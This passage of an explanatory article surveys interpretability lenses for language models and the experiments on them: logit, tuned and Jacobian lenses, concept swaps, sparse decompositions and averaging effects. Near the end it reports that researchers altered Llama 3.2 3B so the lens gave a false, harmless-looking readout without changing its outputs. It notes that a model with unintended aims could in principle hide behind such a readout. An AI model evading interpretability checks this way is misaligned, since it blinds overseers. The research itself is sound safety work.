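An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, which is the same as replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. Like the token lists for attention heads, it is less reliable in earlier layers, because it relies on those layers using the same coordinates as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

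*J-Space* (2026) compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give tentative continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24.

The tuned lens trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token best of the three lenses, and the Jacobian lens does worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they are looking for intermediate steps, not the answer. To test this separately, they wrote six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered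 the concept best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets. It tends to show the final answer long before the model has gone through the steps.

In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix is nearly the identity, and the lens predicts better than the logit lens only because of its constant vector. That vector is the same for every activation, so the improvement in these layers gives no information about the activation.

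The details of how the average Jacobian is computed matter less. An average over only ten passages did better than both alternatives, and holding the attention weights fixed, as in a frozen map, gave similar results.

### Exchanging two words

A word can appear in the list without affecting what the model does next. To test for an effect, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words within the activation. They find the combination $c_sv_s+c_tv_t$ of the source and target words' lens vectors that comes closest to $h$, and then swap the two coefficients:

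$$h'=h+(c_s-c_t)\,(v_t-v_s).$$

For example, let $v_s=(1,0,0)$, $v_t=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $h=(2.3,\,0.4,\,5)$. The coefficients of $v_s$ and $v_t$ are 2 and 0.5, and swapping them gives $h'=(1.7,\,1.6,\,5)$. The two words' scores change from 2.3 and 1.7 to 1.7 and 2.3. The third coordinate stays at 5 because it is zero in both $v_s$ and $v_t$. Since $v_t-v_s=J_\ell^\top(w_t-w_s)$, the swap moves the activation along the contrast explanation for the two words.

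Gurnee and colleagues prompted Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", exchanging "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position changed the answer to "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers. The exchange put the replacement in the top five in 88% of trials.

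Lens vectors are defined by their effect on the output, so it is not very surprising that they can change the next word. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a harder test. When that step was "spider", exchanging its vector for the "ant" vector changed the number of legs in the answer from "8" to "6". Over 50 such questions, the exchange made the new answer the model's top prediction in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "ant" vector simply overlapped with the "6" vector, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

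*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the logit and tuned lenses as having little use for interventions. That seems too strong, because on the two-step questions, removing a concept's logit-lens vector from the activation changed Claude's output about half as much as removing its Jacobian-lens vector did.

### Sparse combinations of lens vectors

To find out how much of a concept's representation the lens vectors capture, Gurnee and colleagues needed a representation that did not come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this concept vector $x$ by a small number of lens vectors with no negative coefficients:

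$$x\approx\sum_{c\in S}a_c\,v_c,\qquad a_c\ge 0,\qquad |S|\le k .$$

The limit $k$ is necessary because there are more lens vectors than dimensions, so many combinations can give the same activation. Suppose "fire", "heat" and "warm" have the lens vectors $(1,0)$, $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.89,\,0.45)$. The activation $(1.6,\,0.8)$ is "fire" plus "heat", but it is also about 1.79 times "warm". All three words have high scores, so an ordinary list would include them all, while a decomposition with $k=1$ keeps only "warm". In practice, an algorithm called gradient pursuit adds vectors one at a time to find a good combination, though not necessarily the best one.

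Gurnee and colleagues based the limit on a comparison between lens vectors and random directions. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors typically improve the fit to an activation more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the random directions explain.

They used $k=16$ for the concept vectors, and the lens vectors captured a median of only 6–7% of the variance. For a set of 90 two-step questions, they built each concept vector from prompts that imply the same unspoken concept in different ways. With $k=25$, the lens vectors typically captured 10–15%. They then repeated the exchanges with each part separately.

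| What they exchanged | Naming an item: target in top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector built from lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, they held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, so later layers could not rebuild the concept in a form the lens detects. This removed most of the remainder's effect.

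In the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size. The 59% therefore measures how strong the lens part's effect is relative to its size, not how much it contributes at its normal, much smaller size. The gap between 59% and 5% is also partly expected from the fitting method. A good fit leaves a remainder roughly perpendicular to the chosen lens vectors, so according to the lens, the remainder should hardly change those words' scores. The experiment confirms this for large changes on real prompts, which an average of derivatives does not guarantee.

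The small share of variance isn't a reason to doubt the result. A lens vector is a filter, which gives the weights for computing a score from an activation. A concept vector is closer to a pattern, which shows how the activation differs when the concept is present. In one version of the two-input distractor model, the filter was $(1,-1)$ and the pattern was $(2,1)$. The part of the pattern along the filter has only 10% of the pattern's squared length but all of its effect on the output. The other 90% lies along $(1,1)$, which the filter gives a score of zero.

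The words in a sparse decomposition are less certain. Adding the same vector to every class direction doesn't affect the probabilities, but it changes all the lens vectors, so a different set of words may then fit best.

### Words that appear but have no effect

Gurnee and colleagues compare the part of the activation that the lens vectors capture to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a limited store that many processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. The average matrix isn't enough to tell whether the comparison is apt, but if it is, many different operations should respond to the same lens vector.

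The results partly support that prediction. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, and the exchange produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the activation had little overlap with the source word's lens vector before the exchange, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way.

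Another experiment used Spanish passages that never named the language. When the prompt asked for a famous author in that language, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the prompt asked for a continuation of the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the exchange. "Spanish" appeared in the lists for both tasks, so a word's presence in the list doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task. Changing a lens vector may also alter only some uses of the same information.

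### What survives the average

Averaging removes any effect whose sign varies from one context to the next, as it did with the two sides of the absolute-value function. It can also change the number of strong channels in either direction. Take the diagonal matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each has a stable rank of 1.06, but their average has two equal channels and a stable rank of 2. Conversely, the matrices with diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both have a stable rank of 2, but their average has a single channel.

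Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive. For an input direction $v$ of length one, they write the strength of the average matrix as a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect of a change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points in the same direction at all later positions, and lower if effects at different positions cancel. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same thing across contexts.

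Suppose that a change along $v$ shifts one output coordinate by 4 and 2 at the next two positions in one context, and by 1 and −3 in another. The average size of these shifts is 2.5. Averaging over positions within each context gives 3 and −1, whose average size is 2, so $\rho_\tau=2/2.5=0.8$. Averaging 3 and −1 over the two contexts gives 1, so $\rho_c=1/2=0.5$. The averaged effect is $2.5\times0.8\times0.5=1$, less than half the typical size of a shift.

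This helps explain some of the word lists. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the list across a range of layers. According to Ostrow and colleagues, the lens gives more weight to such content because it stays the same across positions. Grammatical information that changes with every word tends to cancel out. None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$, so a direction can dominate the average matrix and still account for almost none of the variance.

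The formula is true by definition, so Ostrow and colleagues examined how its three factors behave in real models. They computed lenses for four open models from Wikipedia text and measured the factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors fell steadily from the lens's strongest direction to its weaker ones, and these directions were more coherent than random ones. They also trained small transformers on sequences generated from three hidden variables. When they varied how long each variable persisted or how fast it rotated through its states, the lens nearly always ranked the variables in the order the theory predicts. The results were noisier when the variables differed in context coherence.

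Large Jacobians also influence the average more than small ones. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of position pairs in Qwen3-8B accounted for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Averaging over only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

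### How far the average reaches

Cancellation gets worse with more layers between the activation and the output. Wang and Reid studied this in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), using an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, and two looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 was set to repeat a core of four layers sixteen times.

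Their test prompt was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". They first confirmed that the model represented "Italy" at both an earlier and a later layer. Then they used average Jacobians to carry an activation from the earlier layer to the later one and checked whether "Italy" could still be recovered.

| Average map | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity to the later activation | "Italy" recoverable |
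|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, within the stack | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, from one loop to the next | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary matches the later activation more closely than Qwen's map does, but it loses the one concept that matters. As with the weak channel in the three-input network, a good overall approximation can miss the part that is needed. Training forces Ouro to make the end of each loop readable as words. Wang and Reid argue that the next loop then re-encodes the content nonlinearly, in a way no average matrix can capture. A lens that ends at the output of the loop it starts in works much better.

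In Huginn, the lens reaches only about two repetitions ahead. In 98% of trials within that range, Wang and Reid could redirect concepts that the model had computed itself. But when they injected a new concept, Huginn named it in none of 97 trials, whereas Ouro could name injected concepts. The success with injected concepts in other models therefore does not extend to every transformer.

### Slopes and derivatives

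Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational and their own as causal. The difference is less clear-cut than it sounds. Yan and colleagues show that if the activations have a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a function $f$ equals the slope of an ordinary linear regression:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right]=\operatorname{cov}(f(h),h)\,\operatorname{cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

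For $f(h)=h^3$, where $h$ is a single number, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3 if $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If $h$ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The formula also treats the final vector as a function of one activation, although that vector depends on other positions too. Yan and colleagues compare their theory with measured errors in Qwen3-8B, but their total adds the squared error of an output to the squared error of a slope. These two errors have different units, so the reported agreement is hard to interpret.

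Gurnee and colleagues use the same identity to extend the lens to words of more than one token. These words have no row in the unembedding matrix, so the lens can show only fragments of them, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". For each of about 12,700 words, they average the activations from passages that end just before the word, subtract the overall average and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The last step turns a pattern into a filter, in the terms of the distractor model. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". However, like the tuned lens, these vectors sometimes show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

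### Activations the model never produces

The example with $h=\pm1$ reveals a deeper problem. The functions

$$h,\qquad h^3,\qquad \tfrac12(3h-h^3)$$

are all equal at both values, so no input that ever occurs can tell them apart. Their average derivatives are 1, 3 and 0. A lens for the third function would show that $h$ has no effect on the output, although $h$ determines it completely.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, apply this point to the Jacobian lens. A model's activations occupy only a small part of the residual stream, like a curved surface in a space with many more dimensions. The Jacobian includes the effects of moving along this surface and of moving off it, to activations the model never produces. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can alter a smooth function off the surface so that its average Jacobian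 changes almost arbitrarily, without changing its output for any activation on the surface.

The proof concerns smooth functions in general, and a transformer's weights might not allow such changes. But Mackey and colleagues modified Llama 3.2 3B so that the lens ranked "toaster" first and "banana" 83rd for a sentence about bananas, with almost no change in the model's predictions. A model with aims its developers did not intend could therefore, in principle, have a harmless-looking readout.

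Mackey and colleagues tried to fix this in Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B by averaging only the effects of moving along the surface. They estimated the surface's directions from how changes to the input embeddings would move the activation. The restricted lens was much worse at recovering intermediate concepts, and the discarded part contained much of the useful information. Effects along the surface increasingly cancelled out in the middle and late layers, where most of the readable content is. The off-surface part is informative in these models presumably because ordinary training favours simple functions, which behave similarly on and off the surface, but it may not be informative in every model.
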